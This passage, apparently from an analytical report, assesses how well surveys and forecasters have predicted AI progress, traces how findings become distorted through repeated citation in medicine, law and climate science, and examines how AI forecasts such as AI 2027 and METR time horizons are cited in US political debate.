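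Respondents gave 33 of the 39 tasks at least a 50 percent chance of being feasible by 2033. The table shows when the combined forecast reached 50 percent for seven of them.

| Task | 50 percent chance | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Write a high school history essay that earns high grades and passes plagiarism detectors | By 2028 | Met, probably by the time of the survey |
| Build a website that processes payments, from a set of specifications | By 2028 | Very probably met |
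| Fine-tune an open language model so that it does better on a benchmark | By 2028 | Very probably met in 2025 |
| Match the best human entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | By 2033 | Very probably met |
| Find and patch a security flaw in open-source software with over 100,000 users | By 2033 | Probably met |
| Routinely devise and prove theorems that top journals would publish | After 2033 | Partly met |
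| Solve a long-standing open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, without more human input | 2047 or later | Riemann hypothesis proved in November 2026, with a mathematician guiding the AI |

Most of these verdicts are inferences. By May 2026, for example, an AI model could complete software tasks that take people about three hours, with 80 percent success. That is enough to build a simple payment site but perhaps not a large one, and ESPAI didn't specify the size.

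The evidence on fine-tuning is closer to the question. RE-Bench is a set of open-ended machine learning problems, including fine-tuning a small language model, on which human experts score 1. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, a review by the research group Epoch AI, reports that the best model scored 1.13 by the end of 2025, though on only five of the seven problems. RE-Bench supplies starting code and ESPAI's task doesn't, but ESPAI's task requires only some improvement. For the security task, the best evidence in the same review is a score of 82 percent on Cybench, a set of problems from professional hacking competitions, but finding a flaw in a competition is easier than repairing widely used software.

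The Putnam is a contest for undergraduates, and AI has already succeeded at mathematics both below and above that level. In July 2025 AI systems reached the gold medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which is for high school students. By July 2026, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026), they had made significant contributions to research mathematics on their own, for example on the unit distance problem, a question about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. Those contributions also count toward ESPAI's task on publishable theorems, but that task requires an AI that does such work routinely and thinks up the theorems itself.

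The forecast for Millennium Prize problems was the furthest off. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and that independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several checking programs. In September, OpenAI had released a solution to another Millennium problem, on the Navier-Stokes equations of fluid flow.

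ESPAI's task required the AI to work without further human input. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes Alpöge steering the search from a simpler mathematical setting and crediting Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. A strict scorer would therefore not count the task as done, but it would be surprising if AI needed another two decades to go from a guided proof to an unguided one. The title of Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) mentions only the AI, while Williams' title mentions only the mathematician, so a lobbyist could quote whichever suited their case.

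The table may make the researchers look more cautious than they were. Every date in it is 2028 or later, so a check in 2026 can find tasks that AI mastered early but none that it mastered late. Even well-calibrated forecasters should see AI master about half their tasks before the 50 percent date. The table also leans toward mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. Nobody can say until 2033 whether the dates for assembling LEGO sets or running a five-kilometer race were too early.

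### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose extinction estimates Narayanan and Kapoor criticized, also included questions about the near future. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 of its 172 questions to come due. Four were about AI performance: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), QuALITY (questions about long texts) and the Olympiad. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome of each question.

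| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

One unlikely event is weak evidence of bad forecasting, since things with a 10 percent chance happen one time in ten. Four are stronger evidence, but how much stronger depends on whether they were independent. If they were, the chance of all four happening was about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. But faster progress in language models probably contributed to all four. If the four outcomes always occurred together, the chance by the superforecasters' figures could have been as high as 2.3 percent. The superforecasters' record on AI is therefore poor, but their four misses should count as somewhere between one and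 four independent errors.

The same forecasters were too optimistic about green technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least 30 times the actual amount.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. As individuals, neither group beat a simple rule that extends the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was a good deal more accurate, but still no better than the trend rule. This is partly because many questions concerned quantities that change slowly, or unlikely events that didn't happen. Still, an official who needs a forecast for next year should start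 with the trend and ask an expert for reasons to depart from it.

The institute also found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the tournament's 38 short-range questions and their estimates of long-term risks. The experts were less surprised by AI progress than the superforecasters were, but this doesn't show that their estimate of the extinction risk from AI, about eight times the superforecasters' figure, is the better one. The finding is the only direct check so far on Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that short-range skill may not carry over to such risks, and officials can't use it to choose between the two estimates. More questions come due in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1 percent chance and experts 9 percent.

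### Forecasts a year or so ahead

Around the start of 2025, 421 people forecast the year's AI progress in a survey by the website AI Digest. Most worked in AI or had studied it, and half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. Their median forecasts for test scores were mostly accurate. They predicted that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, would be 40 percent, and it was 40.7 percent. On RE-Bench they predicted 1.1, and the best score was 1.13. Their forecast was too low for Cybench (62 percent, when the actual score was 82) and too high for SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs (88 percent, when the actual score was 80.9).

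They did worse on events outside the laboratory. They expected three leading AI companies to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion by the end of the year, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2 percent of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the real share. They gave a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear risks from medium to high, which it did. Of these questions, this one is the most closely related to catastrophe, but it concerns a company's assessment of what a model could help someone do, not actual harm.

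According to Epoch AI, people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 did no better or worse on the year's forecasting questions than people who expected it later. A legislator therefore can't use last year's scores to choose between a witness who predicts AGI in 2029 and one who predicts it in 2045.

The LEAP panel has been surprised more often. In late 2025 its median expert expected the best AI to score 14 percent in 2026 on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, and 33 percent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out in the comments that the section had only 15 problems, so 33 percent meant five correct answers, and earlier models had together solved three. The apparent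 five-year error therefore depends on only a few problems.

The panel's forecasts of METR's time horizon for the end of 2026 also look likely to be too low. When the survey opened in April, the best model's horizon at 80 percent success was 1.5 hours. METR's new measurement in May was already above the public's median forecast of 3 hours and close to the experts' median.

In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), which collected answers in August and September 2025, the panel's median expert also gave AI a 10 percent chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially helping to solve one, by 2027, 20 percent by 2030 and 60 percent by 2040. The Riemann proof came 14 months later. A quarter of the experts did much better than the median, having given at least even odds by 2030. Some of the low answers reflected the prize rules rather than views about AI. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers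 the prizes, waits at least two years after publication before awarding one, and several panelists thought this ruled out the early dates.

The wording of the panel's question also changes the score. LEAP counts a result produced with AI's help if it probably couldn't have been produced without AI, whereas ESPAI's question excludes a proof that a mathematician guided. The same proof can therefore resolve LEAP's question but not ESPAI's.

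### Forecasts that came too early

People have also expected too much of AI. In Michie's poll in the early 1970s, 17 percent of the computer scientists said that adult human-level intelligence was 20 years away, or in the early 1990s. Müller and Bostrom noted that predictions tend to cluster around 25 years ahead, whenever people are asked. Their own respondents gave HLMI a 10 percent chance by 2022, and ESPAI's 2016 respondents gave their version a 10 percent chance by 2025. Both dates passed without it, but that doesn't show the forecasts were wrong, since they gave a 90 percent chance that it wouldn't arrive by then.

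*Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey on progress in AI* checked the survey's first list of tasks about six years later. The surveyed researchers earned a Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better, only a little better than the 0.25 they would have earned by answering 50 percent to everything. Their score would have been 0.26 if they had predicted every wait to be 1.5 times longer, and 0.29 if 1.5 times shorter, so their forecasts for those years leaned neither early nor late. The scoring also depends on who judges whether a task has been achieved. One commenter would have counted "explain a computer's game moves" as achieved because ChatGPT explained its chess moves well, until it started making impossible ones.

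When Grace and colleagues asked again in 2023 about 18 tasks from the 2016 survey, the predicted date had moved later for 15 of them. Some of the 2016 forecasts for those 15 tasks were probably correct, because the 2023 survey kept tasks that AI had already done, and respondents could only give dates from 2023 onward. If people in 2016 expected AI to master a task by 2020, and it did so that year, the predicted date would still have moved later. An advocate who cites the 15 as proof of hype would therefore be overreaching.

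Overoptimistic forecasts on the forecasting site Metaculus were often badly wrong. With well-calibrated forecasts, the true value should fall between the 10th and 50th percentiles four times as often as below the 10th. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* reports that when forecasts were too high, the true value was more likely to be below the 10th percentile than between the 10th and 50th.

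Company leaders have a mixed record too. LEAP panelists who thought a Millennium problem would fall soon often cited the chief executive of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that the company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one within "a year or year and a half". The problem turned out to be Navier-Stokes, which OpenAI solved in September 2026. The forecast had the right problem but the wrong company, and it was two months early. In June 2025 the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, who had no AI product to sell, made a much worse forecast, saying that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about these problems.

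This one success doesn't make company leaders reliable on other subjects. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* notes that its panel predicts much less progress than lab leaders do when they warn of imminent superintelligence. The dates for most of those warnings have not yet arrived.

### Using past errors to adjust a forecast

Since about 2022, forecasters have more often underestimated AI's test results than overestimated them. An advocate might cite this record to argue that HLMI will arrive before 2047, the date in ESPAI's 2023 survey, and that the risk of extinction is higher than 5 percent. The first claim is plausible, but the record doesn't show how much earlier HLMI will arrive. The researchers expected the Millennium problem to take at least 24 years, and AI solved it, with help, in about three. Shortening the 24-year wait for HLMI by the same proportion would have put it in late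 2026, yet machines still can't do every task better and more cheaply than people. The FrontierMath forecast was accurate, and the SWE-bench forecast overestimated AI's results.

Forecasters also learn from their mistakes. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 13 years earlier, probably in part because ChatGPT had surprised people. Moving the 2023 date earlier again because of ChatGPT would count the same surprise twice.

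The claim about extinction is weaker still. If AI improves faster than expected, a danger that depends on its abilities may arrive sooner, but none of the scored questions was about keeping control of it. Waiting will not help much either, because nobody could score the forecasts after an extinction, and survival would barely distinguish a high forecast from a low one. Suppose one forecaster gives a 10 percent chance of extinction within a decade, another gives 1 percent, and an official thinks they are equally likely to be right. After ten years without an extinction, the official should still give the first forecaster a 48 percent chance of having been right, because both had said that survival was likely.

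A judge who asks for a forecaster's error rate could get a useful answer for forecasts of test scores a year ahead, a rough one for forecasts of dates a few years away, and none for forecasts of extinction.

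## How findings change as they are cited

Knowing how accurate a forecast is helps an official only if the forecast itself is reported correctly. Most officials learn of forecasts secondhand, from a speech, brief or article that cites another article. Each writer in the chain can change the meaning slightly, often without having read the original. This is called citation drift, and researchers have traced it far more thoroughly in medicine, law and climate science than in AI.

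### Five sentences about hospital patients

In 1980, The New England Journal of Medicine printed a five-sentence letter from Jane Porter and Hershel Jick of the Boston University Medical Center. They had searched the files of 39,946 hospital patients. According to the text reprinted in Angry Bear's *The Risk of Opioid Addiction*, 11,882 of the patients had received at least one narcotic, and there were only four reasonably well documented cases of addiction in patients with no history of it.

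Four in 11,882 is about 1 in 3,000. Nobody has shown that the count of cases in the files was wrong. But the total included patients who received only a single dose, and the hospital stays were short. David Juurlink, who studies drug safety at the University of Toronto, told CBS News that hospital databases in 1980 were too limited to rule out more cases, including some that doctors discovered after patients went home. The letter had no information about people who take opioids for months to treat back pain.

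In 2017 Juurlink, Pamela Leung and three colleagues reported that 608 papers had cited the letter. According to Inverse, 439 of these (72 percent) used it to argue that prescribing opioids was safe. The Washington Times (2017) reported that 491 (81 percent) did not mention that the patients were in hospital. One paper concluded that pain patients with no history of abuse were "literally at no risk for addiction".

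Leung and colleagues believe that these citations contributed to the opioid crisis by reassuring doctors. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *A cautionary tale* notes that citations more than doubled in 1996, the year the painkiller OxyContin entered the market. That timing fits their view, but it would also fit if marketing had created a demand for reassuring sources and the letter was the most convenient one. In 2007 OxyContin's manufacturer and three of its executives pleaded guilty to charges of misleading regulators, doctors and patients about the risk of addiction. The letter probably helped a sales campaign that would have gone ahead without it, though a count of citations can't show how much.

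In response, the journal attached a warning to the letter, a step that Becker, a physician writing in the BMJ, called unprecedented. Some authors continued to misreport the letter. A review from late 2017, *The opioid epidemic*, states that only four patients had well-documented addiction "after leaving the hospital", but Porter and Jick never examined addiction after discharge. Even *Opioid Consumption After Upper Extremity Surgery*, a later review that criticizes publications for playing down addiction, calls the letter a "study".

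### "Frightening and high"

In *McKune v. Lile* (2002), the US Supreme Court ruled against a Kansas prisoner who had refused to list his past sexual acts for a treatment program because prosecutors could have used the list against him. Justice Anthony Kennedy justified the program by citing how often sex offenders commit new crimes. A year later, in *Smith v. Doe*, the Court upheld Alaska's public registry of sex offenders, and Kennedy quoted his earlier words on reoffending. In *Frightening and High*, Ellman and Ellman (2015) traced the claim to its source.

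| Year | Source | The claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Article in Psychology Today | "as many as 80%" of untreated sex offenders released from prison commit more offenses |
| 1988 | Manual for prison therapists, from a Justice Department institute | Repeats the claim, citing only the article |
| 2002 | *McKune v. Lile* | The rate for untreated offenders "has been estimated to be as high as 80%" |
| 2003 | *Smith v. Doe* | The risk posed by sex offenders is "frightening and high" |
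| 2005 | Iowa Supreme Court | "Numerous authorities" have acknowledged that risk, citing only *Smith* |

The magazine article's lead author was a counselor who ran a treatment program in an Oregon prison. He gave no source for the 80 percent figure, which he contrasted with the lower rate he claimed for men who finished his program. He didn't specify that the new offenses were sexual. The manual's preface disclaimed any official endorsement, but the federal government's lawyers cited the manual in a brief supporting Kansas. Kennedy probably found the manual through that brief.

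By the time of *Smith*, the claim no longer included the words "untreated" and "estimated" or the 80 percent figure. "Frightening and high" is harder to refute than 80 percent because readers have no number to check. The Ellmans found the phrase in 91 judicial opinions and in briefs from 101 cases.

A remark by a Texas state senator was cited in a similar way. She told a 1998 conference on registries that she liked to say sex offenders were the least likely criminals to be cured and the most likely to reoffend. The conference proceedings carried a disclaimer like the manual's. The government quoted the line in its *Smith* brief as coming from the Justice Department, and the preamble to a 2006 California ballot measure attributed it to a Justice Department report.

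The 80 percent figure was not based on data, although researchers had measured reoffending rates. The Ellmans cite an analysis by Karl Hanson and colleagues that combined 21 studies of nearly 8,000 offenders. Among those whom a standard test rated as high risk, about 20 percent had a new charge or conviction for a sex offense within five years, and 32 percent within 15. For the low-risk group, the figures were about 2.5 and 5 percent. Records of charges and convictions miss unreported crimes, so the true rates are higher.

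Courts have since corrected the claim only in part. In 2014 the Pennsylvania Supreme Court struck down automatic 25-year registration for juveniles, noting that only 2 to 7 percent of them reoffend, but the same opinion said that adults "have a high likelihood of reoffense". In Hanson's data, the low-risk and moderate-risk adults, who made up about three quarters of the total, had five-year reoffense rates of 2.2 and 6.7 percent. *Dubious Data Belies Supreme Court’s Stance on Repeat Sex Offenders* describes how a lawyer defending a North Carolina law that kept registered offenders off Facebook told the Supreme Court in 2017 that the Court itself had recognized the high rate.

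### Glaciers gone by 2035

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the United Nations body that assesses climate research. In 2007 one volume of its fourth assessment gave a "very high" likelihood that Himalayan glaciers would disappear by 2035 if the Earth kept warming at the current rate. In the next sentence, it predicted that their area would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometers by the same year. The two predictions contradict each other, and the glaciers already covered only about 33,000 square kilometers.

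Cogley and three other researchers concluded in a 2010 letter to Science, *Tracking the Source of Glacier Misinformation*, that the second sentence was probably a bad copy of a 1996 paper by the glaciologist V. M. Kotlyakov. Kotlyakov's figures were for all glaciers outside the polar regions, and his date was 2350. For the first sentence, the IPCC cited a 2005 report from the conservation group WWF. The WWF had cited a 1999 New Scientist story about an unpublished study that gave no date for the glaciers' disappearance.

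Two Yale students, Bidisha Banerjee and George Collins, found a different route. In Yale Forum's *Drilling Down*, they show that both sentences had appeared almost word for word in an April 1999 article in the Indian magazine Down to Earth, with Kotlyakov's date already changed to 2035. The magazine's table of shrinking glaciers also had an arithmetic mistake. One glacier had retreated 2,840 meters in 121 years, or about 23 meters a year, but the magazine had divided by 21 and printed 135. The IPCC's table had the same wrong number, while the WWF's had the right one, which is hard to explain except by copying. Banerjee and Collins suspect that someone on the IPCC team added the WWF citation after a reviewer complained that the section had too few references, but they call this speculation.

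The panel had several chances to catch the error. The InterAcademy Council's *Climate change assessments* (2010), an outside review of the IPCC's procedures, reports that six experts read the first draft of the section without criticizing it. On the second draft, one reviewer wrote, "100,000? You just said it will disappear." The writing team noted that it had "missed to clarify this one" and left the text unchanged. Another reviewer pointed to research showing that some glaciers in the region were growing. The team replied that it couldn't obtain the papers.

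India's government objected to a similar sentence in the draft summary for policymakers and asked for a supporting reference or a deletion, so the team deleted it. But as The Hindu (2010) pointed out, the government did not object to the more drastic version in the main report. The mistake therefore stayed out of the summary, which officials were most likely to read, but remained in the chapter that a careful researcher would consult.

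The IPCC (2010) admitted on January 20 that the paragraph relied on "poorly substantiated estimates" and that the IPCC's standards of evidence had not been properly applied. It stood by its broader conclusion that glaciers would lose mass faster during the century. The statement didn't mention the year 2035, so MIT Technology Review had to confirm with a senior IPCC scientist that the 2035 claim was the one in question (*Climate Change Authority Admits Mistake*, 2010). According to Scientific American's *IPCC Finally Acknowledges Its “Himalayan Blunder”*, the IPCC's next assessment projected that the glaciers would shrink by 45 percent by 2100 with 1.8 degrees Celsius of warming and by 68 percent with 3.7 degrees.

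Readers did not need to wait until 2035 to see that the forecast was wrong. According to Cogley's letter, the glaciers would have to melt 25 times faster than they had between 1960 and 1999 for it to come true. Readers who know the starting point and the current rate can sometimes tell that a forecast of a physical quantity is absurd as soon as it is published.

News reports of the correction contained new errors. Banerjee and Collins found that The New York Times had misquoted the IPCC's wording about likelihood, and that the Daily Mail had blamed the WWF for the division mistake, which wasn't in the WWF report. Cogley's letter left out Down to Earth.

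### How citations create authority

These three cases are famous because something went badly wrong, so they can't show what normally happens. Steven Greenberg, a neurologist at Harvard Medical School, examined a claim that few people outside his specialty had heard of, though he too chose one he thought had weak support. The claim was that a protein known for its role in Alzheimer's disease also damages muscle in patients with inclusion body myositis. For *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (2009), he collected all 242 papers that discussed the claim and mapped the 675 citations between them.

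Ten of the papers had data on whether the protein was abnormally present in these patients' muscle. Four, all from one laboratory, supported the claim, and six weakened or contradicted it. The four supportive papers received 94 percent of the 214 citations to the ten papers. The same laboratory had also produced two of the six unfavorable papers. Its authors never cited one of those again, although they cited other papers with data on the subject 104 times.

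Selective citation like this needn't be deliberate. In *The psychology of experimental psychologists*, a researcher admits leaving a contrary study out of talks for a year or two, despite having worked with the people who ran it. Greenberg adds that authors have little reason to keep writing about something they didn't find.

He also found that writers cited papers that had no data of their own, a pattern he calls amplification. He counted citation paths, the chains that lead from one paper through others to an earlier one, and 95 percent of them ran through four review articles by the same research group. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations increased sevenfold and supportive paths increased 777-fold. The path count overstates the growth because one new citation can create many paths.

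Greene and Chambers (2015) describe a clear case of amplification in *Pseudoaddiction*. The term "pseudoaddiction", coined in 1989, refers to patients who seem addicted but supposedly just need more pain relief. By 2014 it had appeared in 224 articles, none of which had tested the idea. The 91 court opinions on reoffending resemble those articles.

Greenberg's third pattern is restating a hypothesis as fact. One paper proposed that protein deposits "may represent early changes" in the disease, and a later paper cited it when stating that the deposits come before other damage. Of the 37 citations offered as support for this timing, nine led to papers that didn't discuss timing. Writers also cited a paper as confirming that the protein was present, though it had found none in three of five patients and little in the other two.

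Greenberg showed that the field's confidence came partly from which papers its researchers chose to cite, though he didn't test whether the protein damages muscle. When he simulated a network in which everyone who cited the supportive papers also cited the critical ones, five of the six critical papers became as central as the supportive ones.

### How often authors misquote

Other researchers have measured misquotation in ordinary medical articles by comparing each citing sentence with its source. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) combined 28 such studies and found errors in about 25 percent of quotations. About 12 percent of quotations had serious errors, which generally means that the source didn't support the statement or contradicted it. Their 2025 update, also presented as *Quotation Inaccuracy in Medicine*, drew on 46 studies and put the rates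 at about 17 and 8 percent. The lower figures probably reflect the larger set of studies rather than more careful authors, since the update found no improvement over time.

If each of four writers relies only on the one before and has an 8 percent chance of making a serious error, the chance that at least one of them makes one is 28 percent. These error rates come from medical journals, which have editors and reviewers, and nobody has established whether campaigners, journalists or lawyers do better or worse. The rates are also averages, and a convenient claim can be misreported far more often than a typical one. Four out of five papers that cited the opioid letter did not mention that its patients were in hospital.

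### What changes when the claim is a forecast

Selective citation is probably a bigger problem for forecasts than for the findings Greenberg studied. Greenberg could show which papers had data and whether the data supported the claim. With forecasts, someone who wants an early or late date for human-level AI can usually find a genuine survey that gives one and quote it correctly. Researchers who think the risk of extinction is negligible may also have as little reason to keep writing about it as the researchers in Greenberg's study had to discuss proteins they didn't find.

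Forecasts also have more qualifications that can be lost when they are cited. The opioid letter needed one, and most writers dropped it. An AI forecast may need a definition of the machine, an assumption that science continues undisrupted, and a description of who answered the survey. The clause on disempowerment dropped out of the slogan about half of AI researchers, much as the word "untreated" dropped out of Kennedy's claim.

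Going back to the source exposed all three errors, but it is less useful for checking an extinction probability because there are no measured rates to compare it with, as there were when the Ellmans checked the magazine's 80 percent.

A forecast can become misleading even when it is quoted word for word. Porter and Jick's count of four patients is as accurate now as it was in 1980, but a survey's median date becomes outdated as opinions change.

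Forecasts written in the future tense should be harder to turn into facts through repeated citation. "Machines will probably do every job by 2116" is plainly a prediction, however often it is repeated. Probabilities of catastrophe are easier to mistake for facts, because "there is a 10 percent chance" is in the present tense and sounds like a measurement of something that already exists.

Contested forecasts also attract people who want to find mistakes. The glacier date lasted less than three years in the IPCC's report, partly because climate science had determined opponents as well as glacier specialists. By contrast, the Ellmans published their account 29 years after the magazine article, and few politicians had wanted to defend sex offenders in the meantime. AI forecasts have active critics on every side, so outright misquotations should be corrected sooner. But a forecast for a date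 decades away may go unrefuted until then, unless a trend contradicts it sooner, as the glaciers' rate of melting did. Nobody can score an extinction probability, so writers could repeat a distorted one for as long as they find it useful.

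## AI forecasts in legislation and political debate

American politicians and officials have misreported AI forecasts to argue both for and against restricting AI. They face few of the checks that lawyers face at trial, so a forecast published on a website can reach the White House without anyone asking what it measured.

### AI 2027 and its dates

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, follows a fictional American company whose AI takes over coding and then research during 2027. By the end of that year, the AI has reached or nearly reached superintelligence. In one ending, the United States and China keep racing and AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down and people keep control.

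Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In May 2025 the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat asked Vance whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. *AI 2027* presents the race between the US and China as a warning, but Vance took the race as a reason to doubt that a pause would work.

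The title of *AI 2027* caused more trouble than its story. 2027 was its authors' mode, the single year they thought most likely, not their median, the date by which they thought the chance had reached 50 percent. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20 percent chance of arriving in 2027, 15 percent in 2028, 15 percent in 2029, and spreads the other half thinly over later years. The mode is 2027 and the median is the end of 2029, and the forecaster thinks there is an 80 percent chance that AGI will come after 2027. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives the medians when *AI 2027* was published as 2028 for Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who leads the group, and 2031 for Eli Lifland.

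The group wrote that clarification in January 2026, after five newspapers and magazines had covered its new forecasting model and its later dates. Some of the stories implied that the authors had been confident about 2027. Four compared the most likely date in the old forecast with the new model's median, which made the delay look longer than it was. The same four attributed the date on the model's website to Kokotajlo, but it came from Lifland's assumptions. Inc.'s headline claimed that an expert had predicted AI "Would End Humanity in 2027", although in the scenario people die only in 2030, and only in one ending.

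Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI did move later, from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's moved from 2031 to January 2035. The group admitted that it hadn't reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently. It added a paragraph on uncertainty to the scenario's foreword and changed the website to display Kokotajlo's forecast.

Kokotajlo's forecasts have since moved earlier again, and the event he was forecasting has changed too.

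| When he gave the forecast | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 50% by 2028 |
| August 2025 | AGI | 50% by the end of 2029 |
| January 2026 | AGI | 50% by December 2030 |
| April 2026 | An AI coder that a company would give up all its human programmers to keep | 50% by mid-2028 |
| September 2026 | AI that automates AI research | About 50% by the end of 2028 |
| November 2026 | AI that makes a company's human researchers unnecessary | Likely in 2027 |

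An opponent could compare the January and November rows and accuse him of moving the date by three years in ten months. Part of that difference arises because the rows forecast different events, and AI might replace researchers before it could do everything else.

Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, told senators at a subcommittee hearing on attacks by AI agents that it was unclear when companies would succeed in automating AI research, and that he "would guess about 50% chance by end of 2028". He stated the event, the probability and the date, and called the forecast a guess, so a senator could easily quote him accurately.

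The forecast in the hearing record was out of date six weeks later. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues inferred from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had implied a less than 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November. They revised their dates and called for a pause. Forecasters should change their minds when evidence surprises them, but the hearing record still has the September date, and people will go on citing it.

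### "Effectively proven wrong"

In January 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI. *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift* (Goldman, 2025) reported that by August Altman was calling the term not useful. OpenAI had just released GPT-5, which many people found less impressive than expected.

Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that month that the notion of imminent AGI had been harmful and was "now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, said the "doomer narratives" were wrong and also thought forecasts of job losses were overhyped (Lichtenberg 2025, *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate*).

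No prominent dated forecast had come due. The AI Futures Project's dates were two to six years away, and the median in the latest published survey of AI researchers was 2047. The advisers did have some evidence. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65 percent of the pace their scenario predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent. Kokotajlo had moved his own median for AGI back to the end of 2029 in the same month that Krishnan wrote. It would have been accurate to say that AI was progressing more slowly than the best-known scenario predicted.

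Sacks argued more specifically that people who feared a rapid takeoff had expected one company's AI to improve itself and leave the others behind, whereas the leading models were close together in ability. That is evidence against anyone who thought one company would already be pulling away. *AI 2027* predicted this for 2027, after AI had taken over research, so the 2025 rankings couldn't test its forecast. The group's November 2026 forecast doesn't prove the advisers wrong either, since it is also a prediction. The mistake in August 2025 was to treat a slower year as settling the question.

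### What a time horizon means

Many of these dates depend on METR's time horizons. An AI model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that it completes half the time. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, called the trend in time horizons the best single piece of evidence for forecasting when AI will automate coding. In August they admitted, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, that forecasting from it has "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows how long a horizon an AI would need to replace programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagree about whether the growth in horizons will keep accelerating. In a note published by METR (2026) in January, a main author of its time horizon paper pointed out that this assumption alone could move the AI Futures Project's date for automated coding from 2028 to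 2050.

In the latest figures, from November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues found that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. METR's original paper had extended its trend to a month of human work, or 167 hours, and projected that models would reach it in 2030. A month is about 2.6 doublings from 27 hours, which would take until about September 2027 at the new rate, or until the middle of 2028 at the older rate of one doubling every seven months. A bill's sponsor and its opponent could therefore cite different dates, both based on METR's figures.

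News reports mix up the long-run and recent doubling rates of METR's time horizons. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarizing MIT Technology Review, says the original plot showed a doubling every four months. The long-run trend in the original plot was a doubling every six to seven months, and four months is closer to the pace since 2024.

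A model's two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, and AI models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. The most common mistake is to think the model can work alone for two hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an eight-hour horizon also does not mean that AI can do a day's work in any job. The people METR times are more like new hires or freelancers than staff who know the project, and the tasks are self-contained, with success criteria that a computer can check. Most jobs involve other people and goals that cannot be scored automatically.

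The 50 percent success rate also needs careful reading, because it averages over tasks with very different results. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a version of GPT-5 with a horizon of about two and a quarter hours always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer can't hand over such work unless the results are easy to check. Some tasks are worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98 percent of the time. An author at METR estimates that measuring horizons at a 99 percent success rate would take about 300 varied tasks for each range of lengths, far more than METR has.

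Horizons differ greatly between kinds of work. They are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to look at a screen and operate a computer than for software tasks. One model with a software horizon measured in hours had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. A senator can therefore learn almost nothing from the software figure about what AI will do to warehouse jobs.

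Time horizon estimates are imprecise even for software. METR put one model at 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and its author had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. The growth rate is much more certain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. But a consistent error in the human times, as large as the normal differences between people, would make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. Legislators can therefore cite the speed of improvement with more confidence than a particular model's number of hours.

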